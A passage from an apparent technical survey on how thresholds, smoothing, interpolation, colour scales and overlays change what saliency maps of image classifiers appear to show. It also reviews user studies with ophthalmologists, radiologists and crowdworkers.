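A cutoff at the median marks half of any map without ties, whether the network responded to one small nodule or to the whole lung. *Gradient Attention Map Based Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* compares the regions marked for two networks by intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. With median cutoffs, two unrelated regions in a large image would share about a quarter of it and together cover about three-quarters, so their IoU would be about 0.33 by chance. With cutoffs that each mark 5% of the image, it would be below 0.03.

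A study can use one cutoff for its scores and another for its pictures. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, compared saliency maps of medical images with regions marked by experts. For the scores, they set each cutoff so that the map's region had as many pixels as the expert's. For the pictures, they used the 50th percentile, which they call arbitrary. If an expert marked 2% of a scan, the score would describe the top 2% of the map while the picture showed the top half. Matching the areas is fair when comparing methods, since none can gain by marking more or less of the image, but it can't be done for a new patient's scan that no expert has marked.

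### When the cutoff changes which method wins

Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, varied the cutoff while keeping the maps the same. The study used the 984 boxes that radiologists drew around signs of disease in ChestX-ray14. For each finding, a program kept the part of the map above the cutoff, drew a box around the largest connected piece, and measured its IoU with the radiologist's box. The maps came from class activation mapping, Grad-CAM and Qiu's own method, PACE, which multiplies the class activation map by a map of where the X-ray looks unusual compared with 1,000 others. All these maps are coarse grids from inside a network, so the exact numbers wouldn't carry over to pixel gradients.

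The cutoff is a fraction of each map's own range, and the last three columns give the share of boxes that reached the stated IoU:

| Method | Cutoff | Median box area, relative to the radiologist's | IoU of 0.1 | IoU of 0.25 | IoU of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation mapping | 0.50 | 5.9 | 53% | 30% | 14% |
| Class activation mapping | 0.70 | 2.1 | 59% | 37% | 7% |
| Class activation mapping | 0.75 | 1.5 | 59% | 36% | 6% |
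| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 2.8 | 57% | 35% | 12% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 1.4 | 58% | 35% | 5% |
| PACE | 0.50 | 1.4 | 64% | 41% | 10% |

Raising the cutoff for class activation mapping from 0.50 to 0.70 improves its result by the lenient standard and halves it by the strict one, so there is no single best cutoff even for one method on one set of images. The ranking of methods also changes. By the strict standard, PACE scores 10% and class activation mapping 14% when both use a cutoff of 0.50, but PACE is ahead, 10% to 6%, when their boxes have about the same area. Qiu doesn't claim that either comparison is the right one, because choosing between them would require annotated images that weren't used for the scores, and the benchmark has none.

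The same thing happened on a second collection, CheXlocalize, this time by the lenient standard. PACE was 5.6 percentage points behind class activation mapping at the shared cutoff and 1.3 points ahead after an adjustment for box size, although that lead was not statistically significant. Qiu concludes that such comparisons should always state how large the boxes are.

Raising the cutoff can make the box larger. When the cutoff for PACE rose from 0.50 to 0.55, 58% of the boxes whose area Qiu could recover grew, probably because PACE's maps have several separate peaks. If a compact piece shrinks from 10 pixels to 5 while a long, thin one shrinks from 9 to 8, the long piece becomes the largest and the program switches to it, so the box may be much bigger. PACE's success rate by the lenient standard fell from 64% to 42% when the program used the piece with the highest peak, and to 44% when it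 drew one box around all the pieces. The other two methods' rates changed by about two percentage points at most.

One response is to fit the cutoffs to annotated examples. *CLARiTy* calls the benchmark's two grey levels uncalibrated and fits five settings for each disease, including two cutoffs and the amount of blurring. This should produce better boxes, but they then depend partly on radiologists' annotations, which makes them weaker evidence of what the network itself had located. The radar study found that the best of three cutoffs differed from image to image, so even a fitted value would suit some images badly.

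Another response is to score a map across all cutoffs instead of choosing one. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun et al., 2020) did this for eight kinds of saliency map, using the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of the marked region that is diseased, and recall is the share of the diseased area that is marked. The curve plots one against the other as the cutoff varies. All eight kinds did worse than networks trained specifically to locate disease, and an unlucky cutoff can't explain this result. However, the measure doesn't help someone looking at a thresholded picture, because the picture shows the map at only one cutoff.

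Qiu also tested faithfulness, which none of these scores measures, by covering small squares of each X-ray in turn, recording how much the class score changed, and correlating the changes with the maps. PACE matched the radiologists' boxes best by the lenient standard but had the lowest correlation with the score changes, at 0.15, compared with 0.22 for class activation mapping and 0.20 for Grad-CAM.

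## Smoothing, colouring and overlaying the map

The most obvious fault of plain gradient maps is that they look like static, with bright specks scattered across the object and the background, many right beside dark pixels. Scaling and clipping can't fix this because they treat each pixel separately. People who make these maps usually average several of them, blur one, or delete the specks. These methods make the map easier to read, but they all assume that the specks don't matter.

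### Averaging many maps or blurring one

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of noisy copies of a photograph, usually about 50 of them. Averaging divides the random part of the map by the square root of the number of copies, so 50 copies cut it to about a seventh, and halving it again would take 200. Smilkov and colleagues chose their noise level of 10% to 20% by eye, and the best level varied from image to image. Later work has kept similar settings; *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), for example, uses 5% to 20% noise and about 50 copies.

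Blurring needs only one map, because it averages each pixel with its neighbours. The results can look alike, but they respond to different things. Take a row of five pixels with gradients of 0, 0, 6, 0 and 0, and a blur that averages three neighbours:

| What happens to the 6 in the noisy copies | SmoothGrad | Blur of the original map |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 0, 0, 6, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 2, 2, 0 |
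| It becomes −6 in half of them | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 2, 2, 0 |
| It moves one pixel left in a third of them and one right in another third | 0, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 2, 2, 0 |

SmoothGrad keeps a stable speck sharp and removes an unstable one, whereas the blur spreads both equally. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on explaining weather forecasts, says earlier work overlooked the case in the last row. Earlier theory treated noise as changing the strength of the attribution at each location. The paper argues that in networks with attention layers, noise can also move attributions around the image, and averaging pixel by pixel then smears them.

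SmoothGrad also changes what the map describes, because the average of signed gradients is the gradient of a smoothed model, not of the network in use. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) places SmoothGrad in a large family of methods that explain a smooth substitute for the network, and finds that their common purpose is better visual quality. How much the substitute differs from the network depends on the noise level. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that, for a variant that averages squared gradients, a pixel that looks unimportant at one noise level can look important at another. A reader who sees only the finished map cannot tell which noise level was used.

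### Whether the specks mean anything

Smilkov and colleagues gave two possible explanations for the specks. The network may depend on pixels scattered across the image, in which case the map is correct and smoothing damages it. Or the gradient may fluctuate so sharply that its value at any one image means little. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists a third hypothesis, saturation, in which important features have small gradients because the score has levelled off. Saturation would explain why an object stays dark, but not why the background is speckled.

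To support the second explanation, Smilkov and colleagues tracked the gradient at one pixel while adding very little noise to a photograph. The first and last images looked identical and the network classified every image in between correctly, yet the gradients for red, green and blue changed considerably. This is good evidence that a single gradient map is fragile. It supports SmoothGrad's usual settings less strongly, because the noise in the experiment had a standard deviation of 0.01 and the recommended noise is at least ten times as strong. Noise that strong is visible, and the network may not have been trained on such images.

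Some of the speckle comes from the way networks shrink an image as they process it. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) demonstrates this with a blank image of 16 by 16 pixels, in which every value is 1. A small filter moves across it two pixels at a time, so each pixel meets only one of the filter's four weights:

$$k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The gradient of the summed output is therefore +1 at three pixels in every block of four and −1 at the fourth. The map has a regular pattern although the image has none. Averaging the signed values within each block gives 0.5 everywhere. Taking absolute values before averaging gives 1 everywhere, so the result depends on whether the sign is dropped before or after smoothing.

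In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found similar patterns in full-size networks and traced them largely to max-pooling, an operation that passes on only the largest value in each small block. An untrained network showed the same increase in fine detail after each max-pooling step, which suggests that training isn't the cause. Replacing max-pooling with averaging clearly reduced the increase.

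They then removed the finest detail from the gradient before computing the map, choosing the cut-off separately for each network and attribution method. For one ResNet-50, their faithfulness score rose from 0.18 to 0.28 for the plain gradient and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad. Filtering the gradient helped more than filtering the finished map. In their illustrated example, the best cut-off was 10 cycles per image. In an image 224 pixels wide, this leaves light and dark patches no finer than about 11 pixels across, which is nearly as coarse as a Grad-CAM grid.

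The faithfulness score, like DiffID, is based on how the prediction changes as the top-ranked pixels are restored or removed. This may favour smooth maps, since a restored patch looks more like part of a photograph than the same number of scattered pixels. A second measure, which correlates attributions with the effect of removing random sets of pixels, hardly changed after filtering (from 0.40 to 0.39 for the plain gradient). Muzellec and colleagues explain that this measure has the opposite bias and gives higher scores to fine detail, even in random maps. They also report that filtering helped a vision transformer less than it helped convolutional networks.

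Calling the speckle an artefact can be misleading, however. Changing the image in exactly that pattern would raise the score, because that is what a gradient means. The pattern may reveal a lot about how the network is built but nothing about the bird in the photograph.

The best evidence that networks really depend on scattered pixels comes from deleting pixels, not from saliency maps. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) removed pixels step by step from images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and kept the 5% that best preserved each prediction. The remaining dots were meaningless to people, but networks trained on whole photographs still classified them as accurately as the originals, with slightly higher confidence on average. Randomly chosen sets of pixels of the same size were much less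 informative.

Scattered pixels can be enough for a prediction, but this does not show that the network relied on them when it had the whole photograph. The pixels were also specific to one network. The ResNet18 used to select them correctly classified 94.8% of the images reduced to those pixels, while a second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, correctly classified only 25.8%.

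Saliency maps vary between training runs too. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of a ResNet18 that differed only in their random starting weights and the random order of their training data. They divided the size of the average map by the variation between networks:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

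The ratio was 0.59 for the plain gradient, so the variation was about 70% larger than what the networks had in common. It was 0.70 for integrated gradients and 0.68 with SmoothGrad added, so averaging over noisy images didn't make the networks' maps more alike. Grad-CAM's ratio was 2.36, perhaps partly because its maps have no negative values to cancel in the average. Averaging maps from 30 separately trained networks should raise any of these ratios by a factor of about 5.5.

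What counts as noise depends on the question. Averaging away the differences between networks makes sense when looking for the features of a tissue sample that predict a disease, but those differences may explain why one particular network made a mistake. The evidence doesn't support treating all speckle as meaningless, though a single speck in one map is very weak evidence that the pixel matters.

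### Where the edges of a Grad-CAM blob come from

Grad-CAM maps have no speckle because they start as a coarse grid, which a program enlarges to the size of the photograph. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) calls this coarseness a disadvantage of the method. Viewers may not notice the coarseness because the enlarged map usually looks smooth instead of blocky.

The smoothness typically comes from bilinear interpolation, which fills the gap between the centres of neighbouring cells with a straight ramp. If two cells have values $L_1$ and $L_2$ and their centres are 16 pixels apart, a pixel $d$ pixels along the line between them gets

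$$L(d) = \left(1 - \frac{d}{16}\right)L_1 + \frac{d}{16}\,L_2$$

Suppose that one cell has a value of 1 and all the others are 0. Copying each cell's value to all its pixels produces a square of 256 pixels. Bilinear interpolation produces a rounded peak that fades into the surrounding cells. This peak covers about 157 pixels if the cutoff is half the cell's value, and about 490 if the cutoff is a fifth of it. The network produced only one nonzero value, so the shape and apparent size of the blob come from the interpolation and the cutoff.

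The outline of a blob is poor evidence about which part of an object mattered. *F-CAM* (2021) points out that interpolation ignores colour and texture, so the blob's boundaries needn't match the object's. It also notes that some networks reduce the image by a factor of 32, which leaves a grid of only 7 by 7 cells for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. *F-CAM* trains an additional network to enlarge the map, guided partly by the statistics of the image. This locates objects better, but a sharp boundary may reflect the photograph's colours more than the classifier's calculation. *FeatUp* (2024) instead enlarges the classifier's inner features before computing the map, because a map made from a 14-by-14 grid can't resolve small objects.

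In *Winsor-CAM*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine Grad-CAM maps from every convolutional layer, including early layers with finer grids. They enlarge all the maps to a common size and cap the weight of unusually dominant layers at a percentile that the user can adjust. Raising the percentile shifts the emphasis from edges and textures to larger parts of the object. In one evaluation, they chose the best percentile for each image by comparing the map with the object's known outline. They describe this as an upper bound, and a user with a new image has no such outline.

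The choice of interpolation can also change a test result. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) compares bilinear interpolation with a wider, bell-shaped spread. For the paper's own variant of Grad-CAM, switching to bilinear interpolation worsened an error score from 39.86 to 79.23. For ordinary Grad-CAM, the wider spread improved the same score from 47.94 to 43.64, although the paper describes the resulting pictures as worse than its own variant's.

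### Filling holes and deleting specks

Another way to tidy a map is to edit its shapes directly. Sundararajan and colleagues use two standard operations from image processing, closing and opening. Closing first expands every marked area by a small amount and then shrinks it by the same amount, which fills narrow gaps. Opening shrinks first and then expands, which deletes anything too small to survive the shrinking. In the row of pixels below, 1 means marked, and each expansion or shrinking moves an edge by one pixel:

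| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Original row | 0 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 |
| After closing | 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 |
| After closing, then opening | 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| After opening alone | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |

Closing marks a pixel that had no attribution, and opening then deletes an isolated pixel that had some. Opening alone deletes every marked pixel, because neither pair is wide enough to remain, so a program that opened before closing would show an empty row. On maps with a range of values, the same operations use the largest and smallest values in each neighbourhood, so they change brightness as well as shape.

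An outline takes several further steps:

1. Turn the map into a mask in which every nonzero attribution becomes 1.
2. Group touching pixels into connected components.
3. Add up the attribution in each component and keep the $N$ components with the highest totals.
4. Keep only the border of each one, usually by subtracting a slightly shrunken copy.

The first step works only if weak attributions have already been set to zero. A raw gradient is rarely exactly zero, so most of the photograph would otherwise become one component. The third step favours size over strength. A faint patch of 200 pixels with an attribution of 1 each totals 200, while a small lesion of 10 pixels with an attribution of 15 each totals only 150, so the lesion disappears if $N$ is 1. The last step discards all differences inside the border, so a component with one intense spot looks the same as an evenly marked one.

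These losses matter most where the evidence is small or scattered. Microaneurysms in a retinal photograph are tiny, and an opening would probably remove the dots that were enough for the CIFAR-10 networks. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that a network may rely on a texture that looks like noise, and they recommend making the clean-up a separate control, which at least lets a reader see what it removed.

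### Explaining shapes instead of pixels

Cleaning turns pixel attributions into regions after they have been calculated. Some methods instead choose the regions first and calculate one attribution for each. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) does this with shapes taken from the photograph. For each of a series of grey levels, it finds the connected areas that are brighter or darker than that level and fills their holes. The resulting shapes are either separate or nested, like a pupil inside an eye.

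To find out how much a shape contributes, the program replaces different combinations of shapes with mid-grey and records the class score. With $v(S)$ for the score when only the shapes in set $S$ are visible and $M$ for the number of shapes, the contribution of shape $i$ is its Shapley value, an average over all the combinations to which it could be added:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

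There are too many combinations to try, so the program estimates the values from a sample. It also labels each shape by size and form, which allows explanations such as "a large elongated structure supports the prediction". In a heatmap, each pixel's value is the sum of the contributions of all the shapes that contain it. If a pixel lies in three nested shapes with contributions of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, the heatmap shows 0.6, even though no single shape contributed that much.

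*MorphoSHAP* uses no gradients. On ImageNet photographs, averaged over three networks, it scored 0.876 on a test that restores the most important pixels first, compared with 0.685 for Grad-CAM and 0.435 for integrated gradients. On the reverse test, which deletes those pixels first and where lower scores are better, its lead over integrated gradients was much smaller (0.126 against 0.144). This may be because deleting scattered pixels can easily disrupt a prediction, while restoring them doesn't give the network a recognisable image.

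The heatmaps' crisp edges all come from the photograph. The network affects how strongly a shape is coloured, but not where its boundary runs. Multiplying the gradient by the image has the same problem, although in this method it is explicit that the photograph supplies the regions. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well when a prediction depends on fine texture, which is also where cleaning a pixel map would do the most harm.

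### Colour scales and false boundaries

A colour scale turns each remaining number into a colour. A sequential scale runs from light to dark, or the reverse, and suits absolute values. A diverging scale, such as blue to white to red, has a neutral colour in the middle and a different colour at each end, and suits signed values. A rainbow scale passes through many hues, typically from blue through green and yellow to red.

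The trouble with rainbow scales is that equal steps in the data don't look equal. *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), a study of colour scales for scientific data, expresses the visible change at a point as a product:

$$\text{visible change} = \text{speed of the colour scale} \times \text{slope of the data}$$

A colour scale's speed is how quickly the perceived colour changes as the number increases. Where the scale speeds up, a gentle slope in the data can look like an edge. The study finds abrupt changes in a rainbow scale between yellow and green and between green and cyan. Brightness also rises and falls along the rainbow scale, so a viewer can't rank two values by which looks lighter. The study cites experiments on medical images in which rainbow scales led viewers to miss signs of disease.

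A rainbow scale turns the smooth slope of a Grad-CAM blob into coloured rings. A reader could mistake the edge of the yellow ring for the boundary of the region the network used, even though the slope came from interpolation. A sequential scale with steadily changing brightness would show the same slope without the rings.

Diverging scales can also create a boundary. In the study's tests, a widely used blue-to-red scale changed fastest near its midpoint, producing a narrow band of strong contrast wherever the data crossed zero. This helps if the crossing is important. In a gradient map, however, many values lie close to zero and change sign from pixel to pixel, so such a scale may emphasise trivial differences.

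How well a scale works also depends on how the values are distributed. A many-coloured scale that ranked second for distinguishing evenly spread values ranked considerably lower when most values fell in a narrow range. The study used synthetic patterns and ocean data, not saliency maps, but attributions are usually bunched near zero in a similar way, so most pixels in an unclipped map use only a small part of the colour scale.

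### Where zero falls on the scale

A diverging scale is useful only if its neutral colour means zero. Zennit's *Visualizing Results*, a documentation page for a library of attribution methods, demonstrates what happens otherwise with a ripple pattern whose values run from −0.5 to 1.0. Stretching them to fill the whole scale gives each value $v$ the position

$$p = \frac{v - (-0.5)}{1.0 - (-0.5)} = \frac{v + 0.5}{1.5}$$

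where 0 is full blue, 0.5 is white and 1 is full red. A value of zero lands at one third, so pixels with no attribution look pale blue. Symmetric scaling uses the largest absolute value in the map, here 1.0, as the limit in both directions:

$$p = \frac{v + 1}{2}$$

| Attribution | Position when stretched | Colour | Position when symmetric | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | Full blue | 0.25 | Half-strength blue |
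| 0 | 0.33 | Pale blue | 0.5 | White |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | White | 0.625 | Pale red |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | Pale red | 0.75 | Half-strength red |
| 1.0 | 1 | Full red | 1 | Full red |

In the stretched version, a pixel that supports the class with an attribution of 0.25 looks neutral, and weaker support looks like evidence against the class. The map therefore seems mostly negative. Symmetric scaling corrects this and makes the two colours comparable, so that −0.5 and 0.5 look equally strong. It leaves the darker half of the blue range unused, which is accurate, because the map has no negative values that large.

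This mistake is easy to make with Zennit because its default settings combine the stretched range with the blue-white-red scale. The tint can also go the other way, as in the four-pixel example, where stretching the signed sums would make pixel A faintly red although its sum is zero.

Absolute values need a different correction. The smallest may be well above zero, and stretching the range would give it the colour for "nothing". Zennit's documentation recommends fixing the lower limit at zero. The library can also compress the colour scale after scaling, so that pixels reach the strongest colours at lower values. This has much the same effect as clipping, but a reader checking the scaling code might miss it because it is set in the colour palette.

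### Putting the map on the photograph

A reader needs to see the map and the photograph in the same place to relate them. Most tools blend the two, using an opacity $\beta$ as the map's share of each colour value and $1-\beta$ as the photograph's. Raising $\beta$ makes the map clearer but reduces the photograph's contrast, to half the original at $\beta = 0.5$ and a fifth at $\beta = 0.8$.

Blending also changes the colours of the map. Pure red at 50% opacity becomes pink over snow, dark red over a black coat and dark yellow over bright green grass. The attribution is the same in all three places, but a reader using the legend would read different values. With a rainbow scale, the yellow over the grass could be mistaken for a moderate attribution.

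If the map's opacity increases with attribution, pixels with no attribution are not tinted. But the map then hides the photograph most where attribution is strongest, which is where a reader most wants to inspect it. Showing the map and the photograph side by side hides nothing, but the reader has to match locations by eye, which is difficult for one of many small spots on a retina, though easy for a dog on a lawn.

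Sundararajan and colleagues use the term "layer separation" for the requirement that both the photograph and the map remain visible. Most of their figures place coloured attributions on a greyscale copy of the photograph, so any colour in the display must come from the map. But bright and dark areas of the photograph still make the same colour look lighter or darker, and the reader can no longer see the photograph's own colours. Those colours would be the most useful information if the network distinguished ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

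In an interactive display, though not in a printed paper, the reader can click to switch between the map and the original photograph. Both appear in the same position and neither distorts the other, but the reader has to remember one while looking at the other.

Outlines work in print and leave nearly all of the photograph visible in its original colours. They show where a region is but not how strong the attributions inside it are. Contour lines keep more of this information by joining points of equal value at several levels, as on a map of a mountain. *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) offers both contours and filled heatmaps in a viewer for explanations of weather forecasts. It includes contours because the colours of a filled heatmap compete with those of a temperature or humidity map underneath. In one example, red and blue contours show positive and negative attributions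 for a humidity forecast over Zurich, while the colours beneath them show air temperature.

Contours suit smooth data such as weather fields. On a raw gradient map, nearly every speck would get its own small loop. The map would need smoothing first, and the lines would then follow the smoothed values. *GeoXplain* lets users adjust the opacity and switch between the two styles, and it centres diverging scales on zero by default. Koprolin and colleagues have not yet tested the design with weather scientists.

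## Experiments on what people conclude from different displays

Designers of saliency displays usually choose colours, cutoffs and overlays by eye, and few have tested them on readers. A fair test keeps the attributions the same and changes only the display, so any difference in people's answers must come from the display. The results also depend on what researchers ask, because a doctor may prefer one map to another, or read the two differently, and still make the same diagnosis with both.

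### Plain, clipped and outlined maps of the retina

Sundararajan and colleagues tested their own advice on five board-certified ophthalmologists, who graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy. Each photograph went to two of the doctors, who assessed it independently. The doctor first saw only the photograph and chose one of five grades or marked it as ungradeable. The doctor then saw two displays of the same integrated-gradients map side by side and picked the one that better supported the grading. Doctors could also tick reasons, such as one map missing important features or highlighting irrelevant ones.

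The first comparison used 87 photographs, each shown with a plain map and a map clipped at the 30th and 95th percentiles. The two doctors preferred the plain map by about two to one. Plain maps more often missed important features, and clipped maps more often highlighted irrelevant ones. The doctors tended to choose the clipped map when the plain one left out something essential, as both did for the photograph whose plain map missed the microaneurysms. When the plain map covered the essentials, they didn't find extra highlights helpful. The researchers, who had argued for clipping, concluded that they had probably clipped too aggressively.

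The second comparison, on 51 photographs, was between the clipped map and outlines of the most important regions. The doctors preferred the outlines, again by about two to one, even though the outlines missed features more often. The clean-up before outlining may have deleted small features. In 31 of the 36 judgements against the outlines, the doctor gave missed features as a reason. The doctors preferred both outlines and plain maps to the clipped map, but nobody compared the two directly, so we don't know which they would prefer.

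These comparisons varied only the display, but they measured doctors' preferences rather than their accuracy. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal measure would be how accurately doctors diagnose with each display. They chose a task in which doctors could readily find all the relevant signs themselves, to reduce the risk that a map would simply confirm what a doctor expected, but this also left the maps little room to improve a diagnosis. The error bars treat all 174 judgements in the first comparison as independent, although they came from only five doctors, and one doctor with a strong dislike of busy pictures could have shifted the result.

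A doctor who rates a map lower for highlighting a feature like the irrelevant notch may be penalising it for revealing a real fault in the model. The preference for plain maps therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for people who are checking a model.

### Judging whether a map matches an object

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, studied perception instead of preference. They asked 90 people, 49 recruited online and 41 college students, to judge whether Grad-CAM maps matched an object in a photograph. All three groups saw the same underlying maps, but thirty people saw them as thresholded masks, thirty as contour lines and thirty as heatmaps.

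Each participant completed 60 trials. In each trial, they saw nine versions of one map, with different cutoffs or colour ranges, and selected every version that captured the object well. The result was the number of versions selected, from 0 to 9. Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose maps that were hard to judge. A third of the maps overestimated the object, meaning that they covered at least three-quarters of it but most of the marked area lay outside it. Another third underestimated the object, and the rest partly overlapped it.

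The type of display had no significant effect on its own, but it changed how closely people's answers followed the real overlap between map and object (IoU). For every 0.1 increase in IoU, the number of accepted versions rose by about 0.85 with contours and 0.80 with heatmaps, but only 0.44 with masks. Contours and heatmaps didn't differ significantly. In one example, a participant accepted six heatmap versions of a map of a polar bear, while another accepted only three masks made from the same map. Every marked pixel in a mask looks equally important, but Zhao and colleagues suggest that people looking at a heatmap can disregard the fainter areas around an object.

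People also accepted maps that covered too much more readily than maps that covered too little:

| Maps and display | Accepted versions out of nine |
|---|---|
| Underestimated objects, all displays | 2.41 |
| Overestimated objects, all displays | 3.59 |
| Overestimated objects, masks | 2.63 |
| Overestimated objects, heatmaps | 3.90 |
| Overestimated objects, contours | 4.24 |

This tolerance could mislead anyone checking a model. If a map of a boat spreads across the water, the network may be using the water to recognise boats. Someone who accepts the map because it covers the boat could miss this, and the table suggests that this is more likely with a heatmap than with a mask.

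Some of the difference between masks and heatmaps may come from which versions were offered rather than from how people see them, because the number of accepted versions depends on the choices available. A mask has one setting, its cutoff. The nine cutoffs were spread across the whole range, so some masks probably marked nearly everything and others nearly nothing. A heatmap has two settings, the ends of its colour range.

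A second analysis looked at which settings people accepted. They favoured high cutoffs for maps that overestimated the object and low cutoffs for maps that underestimated it. For heatmaps, the lower end of the colour range had the most influence. These choices are sensible ways to match the object, but someone who moves a slider until the picture looks right will shrink a map that is too large and enlarge one that is too small, so both end up fitting the object. This makes the map more plausible and hides a mismatch that might have been informative.

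Participants did not have to judge whether the network was right or predict what it would do next. The results are also limited to Grad-CAM's smooth blobs and to people with no known background in AI. Speckled pixel gradients would be much harder to display clearly with masks or contours.

### Three colour scales

For *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), 455 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at 16 photographs with heatmaps in March 2025 and judged whether the classifier had labelled each photograph correctly. They also rated their confidence, their mental effort and how efficiently they could work. Each person saw maps from one attribution method in three colour scales. These were the familiar blue-white-red, a softer version of it called Coolwarm, and Cividis, which runs from blue to yellow and was designed for people with colour vision deficiency.

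The participants were right 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance, but their mean confidence was 73%. They gave the more popular of the two answers 70% of the time when it was right (recall 0.70) and 67% of the time when it was wrong (specificity 0.33). Individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, compared with the 12.5 expected from pure guessing on 16 questions, so there is no sign of a skilled minority.

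Labarta and colleagues report that accuracy did not differ significantly between the colour scales. This is weak evidence that colour doesn't affect decisions, because a better scale can't help much with a task people can't do at all. In addition, the significance tests they list in support compare participants with and without visual impairments under each scale, rather than comparing the scales with one another.

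The differences that did appear were in how people felt about the task. Seventy-eight participants reported a visual impairment, which was colour blindness for 55 of them. They were less confident than the others and found the task more effortful. In the table, 0 would mean no gap between the two groups, and 1 would mean that every participant without an impairment gave a more favourable rating than every participant with one:

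| Colour scale | Gap in confidence | Gap in effort | Gap in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-white-red | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Cividis | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Coolwarm | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The gaps were larger with Cividis, a colour scale designed for accessibility, than with blue-white-red. Labarta and colleagues conclude that designing a scale for accessibility doesn't necessarily make it accessible in practice.

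The experiment is a good argument for testing colour scales on the people they are meant for, but it doesn't establish that Cividis makes things worse. The study tested whether each gap differs from zero but doesn't report a test of whether one gap is larger than another. Its statistics are also hard to reconcile. The table of results gives the same group sizes for all three scales, so a larger gap should have a smaller p-value. Yet the confidence gap of 0.46 for Cividis has a p-value of 0.0016, while the gap of 0.30 for blue-white-red has one below 0.0001. Fewer people may have contributed to the Cividis and Coolwarm results, which would make those gaps less certain. Cividis also differs from the other two scales in more than accessibility, since it has no neutral colour in the middle to stand for zero.

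### The same findings drawn in three ways

The best evidence that a display can change correct decisions comes from a study of chest X-rays. Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*, used a commercial program that marks suspected abnormalities and gives each one a confidence score. Five trainee radiologists read 249 X-rays of emergency patients three times, at least a month apart, with a different display each time. One display outlined each finding and printed its confidence score beside it. Another used a heat map, from blue for low confidence to red for high. The third combined the two. The order of the displays was random for each reader and X-ray.

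An experienced chest radiologist, who also had each patient's CT scan, had identified clinically significant abnormalities in 162 of the X-rays. The trainees' answers could therefore be right or wrong:

| Reader and display | Abnormal X-rays recognised | All X-rays judged correctly | Individual abnormalities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees, outline | 68.2% | 75.2% | 63.9% |
| Trainees, heat map | 70.3% | 76.5% | 66.8% |
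| Trainees, both | 71.5% | 77.0% | 67.5% |
| Program alone | 84.6% | 77.8% | 81.4% |

The combined display was significantly better than the outline on all three measures. The heat map was significantly better than the outline only for individual abnormalities. The trainees correctly identified about 89% of the normal X-rays as normal with every display, so false alarms hardly changed.

The effect is small. The 3.3-percentage-point difference in the first column amounts to about five of the 162 abnormal X-rays for each reader. A repetition might well give somewhat different results, because there were only five readers, all trainees, and two of the significant results have p-values of 0.037 and 0.043. Still, the experiment held the program's findings constant and found a difference in how many answers were correct.

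The last row of the table shows that the program recognised far more of the abnormal X-rays than the trainees did while using it, so they must have rejected many of its correct findings. Hong and colleagues think that colour may have drawn more attention to the findings. A more eye-catching display helps when the program is right, but it could do harm if the program often raises false alarms.

The colour in these heat maps stands for the program's confidence that it has found an abnormality, so they are not gradient saliency maps. The displays also differed in whether they showed confidence as a number, a colour or both. The result therefore shows that drawing style can affect a diagnosis, but not how large the effect would be for a speckled gradient map.

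Three of the trainees liked the combined display best, one preferred the outline and one preferred the heat map. The combined display also got the highest score for visual fatigue, which might matter more in a full working day than in an experiment.

### How people read coloured words

Sundararajan and colleagues excluded text from their 2019 discussion of displays. They argued that an explanation of a text model can give one number for each word, which avoids the problems of displaying pixels. In practice, most tools colour the words instead, and people misread the colours.

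Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews, with the words shaded in red. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so if participants had judged by colour alone, nothing else about a word would have predicted its rating.

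Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because longer words have a larger coloured area, and then fell. They were lower for words in longer sentences and higher for words with a strongly positive or negative meaning, so people seem to have combined the colours with their own view of what matters in a review. One participant rated a red full stop only 3, explaining that it was unclear why a full stop would be important. Others treated a very pale shade as no colour, much as viewers miss the darkest pixels of a heatmap.

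A second study, with 25 participants, used German sentences and a model said to be checking facts. It confirmed the effects of word length and sentence length, and also found that words in capitals seemed more important to participants.

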